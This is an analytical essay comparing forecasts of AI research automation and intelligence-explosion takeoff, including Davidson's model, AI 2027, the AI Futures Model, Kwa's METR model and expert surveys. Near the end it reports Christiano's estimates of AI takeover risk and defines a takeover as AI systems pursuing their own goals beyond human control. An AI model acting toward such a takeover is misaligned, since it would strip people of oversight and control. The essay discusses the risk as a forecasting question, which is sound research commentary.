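Ramez Naam argues that the loop is still far too weak to sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimates that it would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger. He expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but no sudden jump to superintelligence, and he admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

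Naam bases his chart of the loop on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, who found a much smaller shortfall than he did. They estimate that each ECI point raises research productivity by about 9%. The loop needs 15%, so it would have to be only 1.7 times stronger. If Naam's range refers to the same 15% threshold, it would imply a gain of only 1.5% to 3% per point.

If the benchmark score rises 14 points in a year, a 9% productivity gain per point would compound to make research 3.3 times as productive. The lower figures would make it only 1.23 to 1.51 times as productive. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much a higher benchmark score helps a researcher.

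Cunningham and colleagues relied on employees' reports of their own productivity, but Naam puts more weight on OpenAI's records of real research tasks. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without help only 86% of the time. At that rate, a model would complete ten such steps in a row without help 22% of the time, if failures were independent and nobody corrected them.

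But how often a model succeeds without help is a poor measure of how much AI contributes now. A model that gets most of the way through a task and then needs a hint counts as a failure, though it may have saved its user an afternoon. According to METR, AI speeds up research at Anthropic mostly by assisting people. If that is also true at OpenAI, a calculation based on autonomous work will underestimate the feedback loop.

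Naam also argued in September that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's November assessment of Anthropic makes that claim much harder to defend, at least for that company. His broader argument still holds, because a doubling in speed doesn't show that the feedback loop can sustain itself, and METR's finding of no clear bottleneck covers only the next twelve months.

### The rising cost of progress

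The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas looked at what companies spend on research, in work that Noah Smith summarises in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last. They also estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

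Progress can speed up and become more expensive at the same time. If a company triples its spending and its models improve by 20 points a year instead of 15, progress is a third faster but each point costs 2.25 times as much.

Needing more and more researchers to keep progress steady doesn't by itself show that r is below 1, though. In the earlier example with an r of 1.2, steady progress took 78% more researchers for each doubling of software efficiency, yet progress accelerated once AI did the research.

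The estimate therefore depends on whether past spending is a good guide to research done by AI. Spending is also an imperfect measure of effort. When companies compete for the same few researchers and double their pay, they spend more without getting more research, which makes the returns look worse than they are. I am convinced by the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, but it leaves open whether AI labour will grow fast enough to compensate.

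### The comparison with mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, used to think superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the top experts in every field by 2030.

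Patel's main reason is how suddenly AI improved at mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. By 2025 they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. He argues that AI improves this quickly in any field where a computer can check answers and a model can practise thousands of times, and that AI research is one of those fields.

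Toby Ord objected that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or find profound new areas of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a famous problem without those abilities. He thinks they matter even less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand their subject while companies mainly want a method that works. His example is the transformer, introduced in a 2017 paper. Many researchers had already seen the value of attention, its central mechanism, and Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas believes someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. An AI that patiently combined existing ideas might have done so.

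Cindy Wu, another critic, argued that most of the difficulty lies in turning vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers that good measures already exist. Researchers can test how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. He adds that improvements in learning methods tend to spread to other tasks, as the transformer did from translation to writing and images.

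The comparison is less convincing when it comes to checking results. A computer can check a formal proof with little compute, but testing a new way to train large models may take a large training run. Patel estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, because today's AI already works about ten times as fast and doesn't stop at night. With compute fixed and an elasticity of 1, as in Ho and Whitfill's baseline, 50 times as much labour would multiply research input by only 3.7. Patel's forecast depends on small experiments predicting what will work in large models, or on AI having good enough research judgment to need far fewer large experiments.

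The feedback also depends on skill at AI research leading to general ability. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that it does in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (2026). If intelligence consists mostly of many separate skills, a company would have to work on each of them, and very fast progress in mathematics and coding might do little to improve AI at most other jobs. Hanson also lists other explanations for the recent speed-up at Anthropic, including a one-time jump and a shift of computing power towards reinforcement learning.

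### Which experiments would help?

Ho and Whitfill think that more theory and more analysis of existing data would now add little. They propose experiments to find out:

- how much software progress comes from better data, as opposed to better algorithms
- how much researchers achieve when somebody gives them different, randomly chosen amounts of computing power
- how well methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones

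Patel helped run something close to the first of these. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data had improved pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, more than better designs had. Ho and Whitfill had written that such a result could make a software explosion less likely, because a company can't necessarily produce better data just by running more AI researchers.

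Patel is more optimistic. The data got better mainly because people found better ways to filter it and to generate synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can do that without being experts in law or medicine, so an AI doing research might be able to do it too.

That answer covers pre-training but not the later stages, where companies pay specialists for examples and detailed marking schemes. A few months earlier, Patel himself argued in *The sample efficiency black hole* that each skill required data from at least hundreds of human experts, and that data was the real driver of progress. He now expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times more training environments than exist today. If those engineers still need a specialist to define good work in each field, reliance on human experts will remain one of the limits on the feedback.

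Nobody appears to have published the second experiment, which would test the compute bottleneck most directly. A company could give similar teams different compute budgets for six months and compare what they discover. If the teams with a tenth of the compute found nearly as many useful improvements, a large AI workforce could probably make fast progress on existing chips. The third experiment is harder for outsiders, because testing whether a method works at the frontier takes a frontier-sized training run, which only a few companies can afford.

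## How do the full forecasting models reach their dates?

Nobody has measured how much AI progress speeds up further AI research, but forecasters can still put their best guesses into a complete model and calculate a date. Such a model needs estimates of how far today's AI is from some milestone and how fast companies will close that gap, including the speedup they get from using AI. Forecasters disagree mainly about how to measure the gap and how much AI will help with the research before it can do all of it.

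### Davidson's model

Several later models build on the one in Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) as AI able to do 20% of them. He thought anything from ten to 100 million times was plausible.

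He then estimated how fast the effective compute of the largest training run would grow. It grows when software improves, chips get cheaper and companies spend more. He expected it to grow about 3.2-fold a year on average without any help from AI. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase takes eight years.

Davidson replaced this rough calculation with a simulation of the economy. Modelling human investment and its bottlenecks in more detail lengthened takeoff to 12 years, and letting AI automate part of the work shortened it to five. He then ran the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The median takeoff fell to about three years, partly because AI research might be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. Takeoff took less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

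Davidson's model predicted human-level AI in 2040 under his preferred settings. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and the AI Futures Project reports that newer data move the model's median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Davidson designed the model for the period before full automation. His best guess was that going from full automation to superintelligence would take less than a year, but he did not design the model to forecast that step.

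### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a technical supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, concentrates on that later period, starting from a "superhuman coder" in March 2027. With 5% of its computing power, a company could run 30 times as many of these coding agents as it has human researchers, each 30 times as fast as its best programmer. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

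For each step between milestones, the two forecasters estimate how long human researchers would need without AI help or additional computing power. They then divide that time by the progress multiplier, which rises during the step as the AI improves.

| Step | Human-only time (median) | Progress multiplier | Simulated time (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
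| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

Research that would take humans more than a century therefore takes about a year. The median date for superintelligence was April 2028, 13 months after the superhuman coder. The medians of the three simulated times add up to only nine months, but the distributions are lopsided, so their medians can't simply be added to get the total time.

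The 19 years in the middle row come from an assumption about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that an AI as good as the company's median researcher takes ten years of research effort in total, and one as good as its best researcher takes 15. Total effort has to grow 1.5-fold to cross that gap. By definition, the superintelligent researcher is twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median, so total effort must grow 1.5-fold twice more:

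15 × 1.5 × 1.5 − 15 ≈ 19 years

If the multiplier stayed at 25, those 19 years would take nine months. If it were 250 from the start, they would take four weeks. With a smooth exponential rise from 25 to 250, the calculation is:

(19 / 25) × (1 − 25/250) / ln(250/25) ≈ 0.30 years

This gives about three and a half months, in line with the simulation. The first half of the human-only work takes 2.7 months and the second half takes less than one month.

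A modest change to the starting assumption has a large effect. Kokotajlo and Lifland also consider a case in which matching the best researcher takes ten more years of effort instead of five. Total effort must then double twice, which would take humans alone 60 years, and the step lasts 11 months. Their 80% interval for this step runs from about two weeks to 56 years.

### Where the multipliers come from

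Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times as fast, but they expect research to become only five times as fast, because people still choose the experiments and wait for the results. They get the figure of five by multiplying several smaller gains. One gain is that a company could give all its computing power to its most urgent project, since the team would have the next experiment ready almost immediately. Another is that the company could catch bugs before they ruin an experiment.

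The same approach gave a multiplier of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which the forecasters thought was too high. They preferred two survey-based estimates, 26 and 24, and settled on 25.

The agreement between these two estimates is less impressive than it seems, because both include the same factor of 2.5 for replacing a company's ordinary mix of researchers with copies of its best one. That factor came from a survey of eight people the forecasters knew who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that research would go 6.25 times as fast if everyone were as good as the company's best researcher instead of its median one. The rise from 25 to 250 also comes from this survey, from the part about research taste, so eight people's guesses had a lot of influence on the final year.

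Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked professional forecasters from FutureSearch how long the first two steps would take. Four of them put the first at 0.55 years, and three put the second at one year. Together, the two steps would take about two and a half times as long as Kokotajlo and Lifland's own estimates.

Amdahl's law seems to rule out multipliers this large if running experiments still takes up much of researchers' time. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI could also speed up progress by choosing better experiments, even if the experiments ran no faster. The multipliers then depend on AI having far better research taste than people.

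### titotal's critique

The takeoff forecast assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. A separate timelines model supported that date. In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal criticised that model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

One version of the model started in 2025 with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take:

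4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The starting horizon doesn't appear in this sum, so even an AI that could do only a nanosecond's worth of human work in 2025 would have an infinite horizon within four years. According to titotal, a Reddit user tested this in the full simulation by cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

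titotal also objected that the original version treated the 10% as certain, and that the graph the team used to illustrate its forecast had not come from the model. Run backwards, the model implied that AI progress had been far slower in 2022, which didn't fit one forecaster's own estimate of how much AI had helped since then. titotal's broadest complaint was that the data could not single out one curve. Two that fitted METR's measurements about equally well gave an infinite horizon by 2030 in one case and a horizon of a few months in the other.

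Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes, but still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts a few errors but rejects most of the criticisms and the verdict that the model was bad.

As titotal conceded, the curve could be a fair approximation over a short period even though it reaches an infinite horizon. The more serious problem is that the date hardly depended on how capable AI was in 2025. It depended mostly on the 10% figure, for which the team offered only informal arguments.

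### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both earlier models with a single one, the AI Futures Model. It divides the path to superintelligence into three stages, with the same feedback loop in each. AI labour and computing power produce experiments, experiments improve the software, and better software makes AI more capable.

The first stage ends with the automated coder. The model extends METR's time-horizon trend to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. This requires guessing the coder's time horizon, and Lifland's median guess was more than a century of human work. The model then simulates how quickly a leading company reaches that point. AI takes over a growing share of coding tasks as effective compute rises, which speeds up progress, while limits on chips, money and hiring slow it down.

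In the model, each extra coder helps less than the one before. A hundred times as much coding labour is only as useful as making the existing programmers ten times as fast, and a shortage of computing power for experiments reduces the gain further.

The second stage lasts until AI matches the best human researcher's research taste, meaning how much a researcher gets out of each experiment. The model multiplies the number of experiments by taste, so tripling taste triples research effort with no extra chips. It assumes by default that a researcher in the top one in a thousand gets 3.7 times as much out of each experiment as the median researcher. AI replaces the researchers with the worst taste first, so its taste makes little difference at first and much more once it is better than nearly everyone's.

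In the third stage, AI does all the research. The central question is whether better taste alone can make progress accelerate, a possibility the AI Futures Project calls a "taste-only singularity". This happens if taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The team based its estimate of how quickly taste improves on how fast AI had passed through the range of human ability on other measures.

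The result is much less explosive than in *AI 2027*, where each doubling of AI's research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. With the new model's median settings, and counting only improvements in taste, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take 19 months at the old ratio and 13 years at the new one.

The new model also includes growth in computing power, which the *AI 2027* takeoff model left out, so AI can still reach superintelligence when improvements in taste alone would slow down. The median settings don't show how widely the results vary. Successive doublings got faster in 38% of Lifland's simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*.

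Lifland published both the model's results with his settings and his own view after adjusting them.

| Estimate, December 2025 | Model | Lifland's overall view |
|---|---|---|
| Median date for the automated coder | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| Chance of superintelligence within one year of the automated coder | 26% | 30% |
| Chance of superintelligence within three years of the automated coder | 43% | 60% |

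He moved the date for the automated coder later, mainly because the model might contain undiscovered mistakes and because a shortage of data could slow progress. His 80% range for that date ran from 2027 to 2085. But he expected a faster takeoff than the model forecasts, because the model omits AI's help in designing and making chips. It also omits the possibility that a company with a vast AI workforce would switch to research that needs less computing power.

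With Kokotajlo's settings, the model forecast an automated coder around 2029. He trusted its takeoff results less than its timelines, and thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more at this stage than exact input values. The group has since moved its forecast dates earlier.

### Why the new model gave later dates

With Lifland's median settings, the superhuman coder of *AI 2027* arrives in January 2027 in the old timelines model and December 2031 in the new one. The AI Futures Project roughly estimated what caused the five-year difference.

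| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less benefit from AI research help before the superhuman coder | about 2 years |
| Slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | about 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | about 1 year |
| New settings, mostly for the time-horizon trend | about 1 year |

Part of the two-year delay comes from correcting a mistake about diminishing returns. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled research productivity, software would improve twice as fast forever, even as ideas got harder to find. It also overestimated how much AI would help in the years before the superhuman coder, partly because of a programming error.

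Much of the five-year change therefore came from correcting and extending the model, and less from new measurements of AI. The first model's range of dates understated the uncertainty because it accounted for uncertain inputs but not for mistakes in the equations.

### One setting, two decades

The new model still has a setting like the 10% that titotal criticised. It controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. Thomas Kwa reports in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* that changing this setting alone can move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

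As a simplified example, suppose AI has a horizon of one hour, the next doubling takes four months, and a work-year is 2,000 hours.

| Each doubling compared with the one before | Time to reach one work-month | Time to reach 125 work-years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 1.8 years | 2.8 years |
| the same | 2.5 years | 6 years |
| 10% longer | 3.4 years | 15 years |

The first three doublings would take 10.8, 12 or 13.2 months in the three cases, and METR's measurements are too noisy to distinguish between them. But the dates at which the three cases reach a time horizon of 125 work-years span more than a decade.

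The table also shows that the problem is much smaller if an automated coder needs a horizon of only a month. Kokotajlo has said he doesn't know whether the required 80% horizon is a month or a hundred years. The forecast therefore depends on both an uncertain curve and an uncertain required horizon, and uncertainty about each makes the other matter more. More benchmark results could narrow down the curve over the next few doublings, but they wouldn't show what horizon would let a company do without human programmers.

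### A model with eight parameters

Kwa built his own model partly to avoid this problem. METR published it in February 2026, after about 15 hours of work. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and it doesn't use time horizons at all. It has two equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C·S))^v)

S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of those tasks, and v sets how quickly f rises. The exponents α and ζ set how much more labour and more compute, respectively, speed up research, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find.

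The first equation is a version of the standard feedback equation. AI does its share of the tasks very quickly, so people can concentrate on the rest. If AI can do half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, and if it can do 99%, each gets 100 times as much.

The second equation relates progress in AI to the share of research tasks it can automate. Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of these tasks in January 2026. At the midpoint, 37.5%, AI could do 0.6 tasks for every one that still needed a person. To reach 99% automation, that ratio has to rise 165-fold, to 99 tasks for every one.

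With v in the middle of Kwa's range, that takes about a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. He assumed software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. If both rates continued, the increase would take 5.7 years and AI would reach 99% in autumn 2031. The full model's median is 2032 because growth in computing power slows after 2029 and growth in software efficiency slows too.

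Under the same shortcut, AI would reach 99% around the start of 2029 at the fast end of Kwa's range for v, and in 2034 at the slow end. In the full model, v and β have the largest effects on the date. Kwa found that the date would fall after 2036 only if both automation were slow and diminishing returns were steep.

He made several deliberately cautious assumptions: that AI never automates all of the work, that capability doesn't grow faster than exponentially by itself, and that extra work on automated tasks can't make up for too little work on the others. Most simulations still produced at least a thousandfold rise in software efficiency and 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. The forecast of very powerful AI in the 2030s therefore doesn't require an explosive feedback loop, but it does require companies to keep adding computing power quickly for years.

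One reason is that α is small. If α is 0.2 and ζ is 0.7, both within Kwa's ranges, automating 99% of tasks makes research only 2.5 times as fast. Having ten times as much computing power makes it five times as fast, and a company whose computing power grows 2.6-fold a year reaches that amount in about two and a half years.

With these settings, AI could do just over half of research tasks by October 2026 but would speed up software progress by less than 20%. METR's later assessment of Anthropic implies a much larger effect, with AI making overall progress there about 1.7 times as fast. If that estimate is right and holds for other companies, Kwa's middle settings probably give AI labour too little weight.

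### How independent are the two models?

The two models' similar dates are weaker confirmation than they seem because Kwa based his model on the AI Futures Model and took his input values from other forecasters' models and from asking around. The models also forecast different milestones. With 99% of tasks automated, people still do the last 1%, which could include the most important decisions. Kwa's model doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill, so METR presents it as a forecast of timelines and not of the takeoff that follows.

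Lifland thought the model was implausibly confident that AI would be able to do 99% of research tasks before 2040, and Kwa agreed that his overall view was less certain than the model. They disagreed about whether measurements of uplift would give a more precise forecast than time horizons. Kwa argued that two good measurements could show how steeply automation is rising. For example, if AI could do 20% of research tasks at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, it would reach 99% in late 2031 on his curve.

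But if the share at the start of 2025 was 30%, the same calculation gives 2041. Nobody measured either share, and a ten-point error in one of them moves the date by almost ten years. Uplift is closer than a benchmark score to what forecasters want to know, but until somebody measures it well, using it doesn't remove the uncertainty that Kwa criticised in the larger model.

### How far could software improvements go?

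A takeoff model also needs an end point, because software can't become infinitely efficient. Davidson and Houlden address this in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which models AI improving its own software on a fixed supply of chips. They rely mainly on past gains in algorithmic efficiency, then adjust the result upwards because new methods also make AI more capable with the same amount of compute.

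Forecasters disagree sharply about the size of that adjustment. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland reported that Davidson's latest estimate of r, the returns to research, was 1.2, while their own assumptions implied about 4. They argue that efficiency gains leave out much of what better algorithms achieve. Researchers can measure how much less compute new methods need to match an old model, but they have much more trouble working out how much compute old methods would need to match a new one. For some abilities, no amount might be enough. The AI Futures Project also objects that Davidson and Houlden convert every improvement into a larger number of AI workers. It considers the quality of those workers' research taste a more natural measure.

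Davidson estimated a 50% chance that full automation would compress three years of ordinary AI progress into one year, according to Kokotajlo and Lifland, who reported his estimate before it was published. He took three years of progress to mean effective compute growing roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times.

By that conversion, the assumed limit on software efficiency matters a great deal. Epoch AI's economic model GATE assumes by default that software can become at most 10,000 times as efficient as in 2025, which leaves room for only three or four years of ordinary progress. Davidson's 2023 model sets the limit at a trillion times, or about ten years of progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider GATE's limit far too low. They argue that the best human researchers are unlikely to be close to the limits of intelligence, because the gap between them and the median researcher is already large and shows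 no sign of levelling off. They admit that this reasoning is speculative.

In a fast explosion, the ceiling determines how capable AI becomes but has little effect on how long the explosion lasts. If efficiency first doubled in three months and each later doubling took 70% as long as the last, software would become 10,000 times as efficient in 9.9 months and a trillion times as efficient in ten. In reality, progress would slow near the ceiling. If each doubling instead took 20% longer than the last, even the 10,000-fold improvement would take 13 years, and growth in computing power would probably matter more than either limit.

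Returns to research may also fall long before software reaches its limits. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, argued that r is probably near or below 1 once you account for the need for experiments and data. If r did start above 1, they expected it to fall below 1 soon after the explosion began, limiting the gain to less than tenfold. By Davidson's conversion, that is less than a year of ordinary progress.

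How much an explosion can improve software also depends on when it starts. If software efficiency triples every year, five years of ordinary progress multiplies it by 243. AI that took over research in 2030 could then make software only about 41 times as efficient under GATE's limit, but four billion times as efficient under Davidson's.

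## How have these forecasts fared, and what do forecasters expect now?

Most forecast dates for superhuman AI are still in the future, so nobody can say yet which forecasting model was right. But some forecasters made detailed predictions for 2025 and 2026 that people can check, and several have revised their dates often enough to show what kind of evidence changes their minds.

### One group's changes of mind

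The AI Futures Project has published an unusually full record of how its forecasts have changed. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, lists Kokotajlo's past median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the group defines as top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). In 2018, on the forecasting website Metaculus, he gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, which the group converts to a median of about 2070. His median had moved to about 2050 by early 2020, to about 2030 by November 2020 and to 2027 by December 2022.

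The early figures are rough because they come from questions about different events. The November 2020 figure, for example, was for a "point of no return". Even so, Kokotajlo had made his two largest revisions, of about 20 years each, by the end of 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027. That was the most likely single year in their forecast, but their medians were later. If a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and 43% after that, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is 2030. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander presented the scenario as roughly 80th-percentile fast, so he expected events to go more slowly. Several news outlets nevertheless implied that the group was confident about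 2027. The AI Futures Project replied that it could not confidently predict any specific year.

The group's dates then moved later. Lifland's median for TED-AI was 2031 when the scenario came out. He moved it to 2033 in July 2025, after the group corrected its timelines model and METR's trial found that AI had slowed experienced programmers down. By November 2025 he had moved it to 2035 because of early results from the group's new model. The AI Futures Project published that model in December. Its forecast for the full automation of coding was three to five years later than the old model's, largely because the group expected less help from AI before then.

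In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again. It now estimated that time horizons, the central trend in its model, were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, compared with the seven months METR had first reported.

Its summer update changed little. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog noticed that Kokotajlo had become slightly more cautious. His most likely year moved from 2027 to 2028, and his estimated chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027 fell from 25% to 23%.

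### The November forecast

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. According to Mowshowitz, Lifland's previous median for the superhuman AI researcher was about 2030. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that the superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

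The group says METR's assessment influenced it more than any other piece of evidence. It calculates from METR's figures that progress at Anthropic is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, a speed-up that *AI 2027* had projected for five months later. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

Lifland and colleagues then estimated the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

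- Extending the recent growth in research taste along a straight line gives July 2027, or September 2027 after allowing for uncertain settings.
- Extending Anthropic's chart of how much of its research AI performs gives late 2027.
- Extending the productivity gains that Anthropic's staff report gives mid-2028.
- Extending the rate at which each ECI point adds more to research productivity than the last gives December 2027. If AI automated almost nothing a year ago, the same method gives July 2027.

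None of these calculations assumes that AI will speed up its own development any further. To include that feedback, the group used its full model and kept only the simulated runs in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7-fold in November 2026. The median date in those runs was February 2027, but it moved later when the group also required the speed-up in May to be only 1.2-fold.

The group published quickly because it considered the subject urgent. It warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought they were very unlikely to change its main conclusions.

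### Where forecasts were too fast or too slow

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions that *AI 2027* had made for 2025. They found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario's superhuman coder was due in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would take 35 months and arrive in March 2028.

The individual measures behind that average varied widely. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that the average came mainly from benchmark scores, data-centre construction and other measures that reveal little about how useful AI is. The group itself estimated that AI had increased research productivity by only 17% of the predicted amount. AI companies' revenue had reached 80% of the prediction, and the group later replied that revenue had since exceeded it.

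Revenue is relevant because customers are unlikely to keep paying for an AI that is good only at tests. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project gave some weight to a forecast based on revenue. The leading AI companies together earned about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, in about six years. The group warned that revenue trends change all the time and that nobody knows how much revenue would indicate AGI.

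In the February grading, AI's contribution to research was the furthest behind schedule, and in the November post the group considered it five months ahead. Some of that change is probably real, since METR also thinks AI's contribution has grown since late 2025. But the group based its two judgements on different evidence, and the evidence for the second came from a single company.

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), has a better reputation. Astral Codex Ten calls it a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the four years that followed, though one of Kokotajlo's co-authors writes the blog.

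Company leaders have also been too optimistic. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He later said that this had happened at Anthropic but not everywhere, and that people had read too much into the prediction. Mowshowitz still calls it "clearly wrong" in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*.

Other experts have made the opposite mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs regular surveys on AI, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Both errors were possible because, up to the end of 2025, AI improved on benchmarks faster than many experts expected but became useful in research more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted. Someone who forecast benchmarks well could therefore still have been wrong about the speed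 of AI research.

### Paul Christiano's forecast

In the interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel described Christiano's timelines as "relatively modest", at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for training chatbots on people's judgements, and now leads the Alignment Research Center. He has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, though he gives his forecasts in a personal capacity.

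By 9 September 2026, Christiano was much more worried. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He thought fully automating AI research could easily take from several months to several years. If it set off an intelligence explosion, he thought the next six months could bring more algorithmic progress than all the years since the transformer was invented.

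Two months later, Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto. He raised his probability of sustained acceleration from 50% to about two thirds, but noted that the data deserved little confidence (Infobae, *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto*, 2026). He told Patel there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nothing slows development (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). His new estimate of the risk of AI takeover the following year was about 10% (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026).

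Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and deciding what happens on Earth, with people as powerless to stop them as a private citizen facing the US military. He says he has no quantitative model and that any number is a subjective opinion. If companies built AI the fastest and easiest way, he would expect roughly a 50% chance of a takeover.

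He gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence if nobody slows down, but his 10% risk of a takeover allows for precautions that might slow development. So dividing the second number by the first would not give the chance that superintelligence, once built, would take over.

METR's assessment and AI's strong performance in mathematics and computer science research changed his mind in the autumn. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that AI brought more advances in mathematics in October than the previous decade had. He thinks machine learning could go the same way. It is messier and needs more computing power, but companies are investing far more in automating it. Infobae adds that he cited a test of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. AI systems did less than 2% of them acceptably a year earlier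 and now do about 40%.

### What other forecasters expect

In April and May 2026, FRI surveyed a panel of experts, along with superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median forecast for when AGI will arrive, assuming it arrives by then, was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

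Metaculus asks about two milestones. Its "weakly general" AI has to pass tests that include conversation, school mathematics and a video game. Its "first general AI system" has to pass harder tests and control a robot well enough to assemble a complicated model car. By late July 2026, about 1,800 people had forecast the first milestone and about 1,900 the second.

The table also includes Patel's forecast, which The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* reports.

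| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work (TED-AI) | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | None stated | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
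| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence | Development does not slow | About 1 in 3 within a year |
| Patel, 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | None stated | By 2030 |
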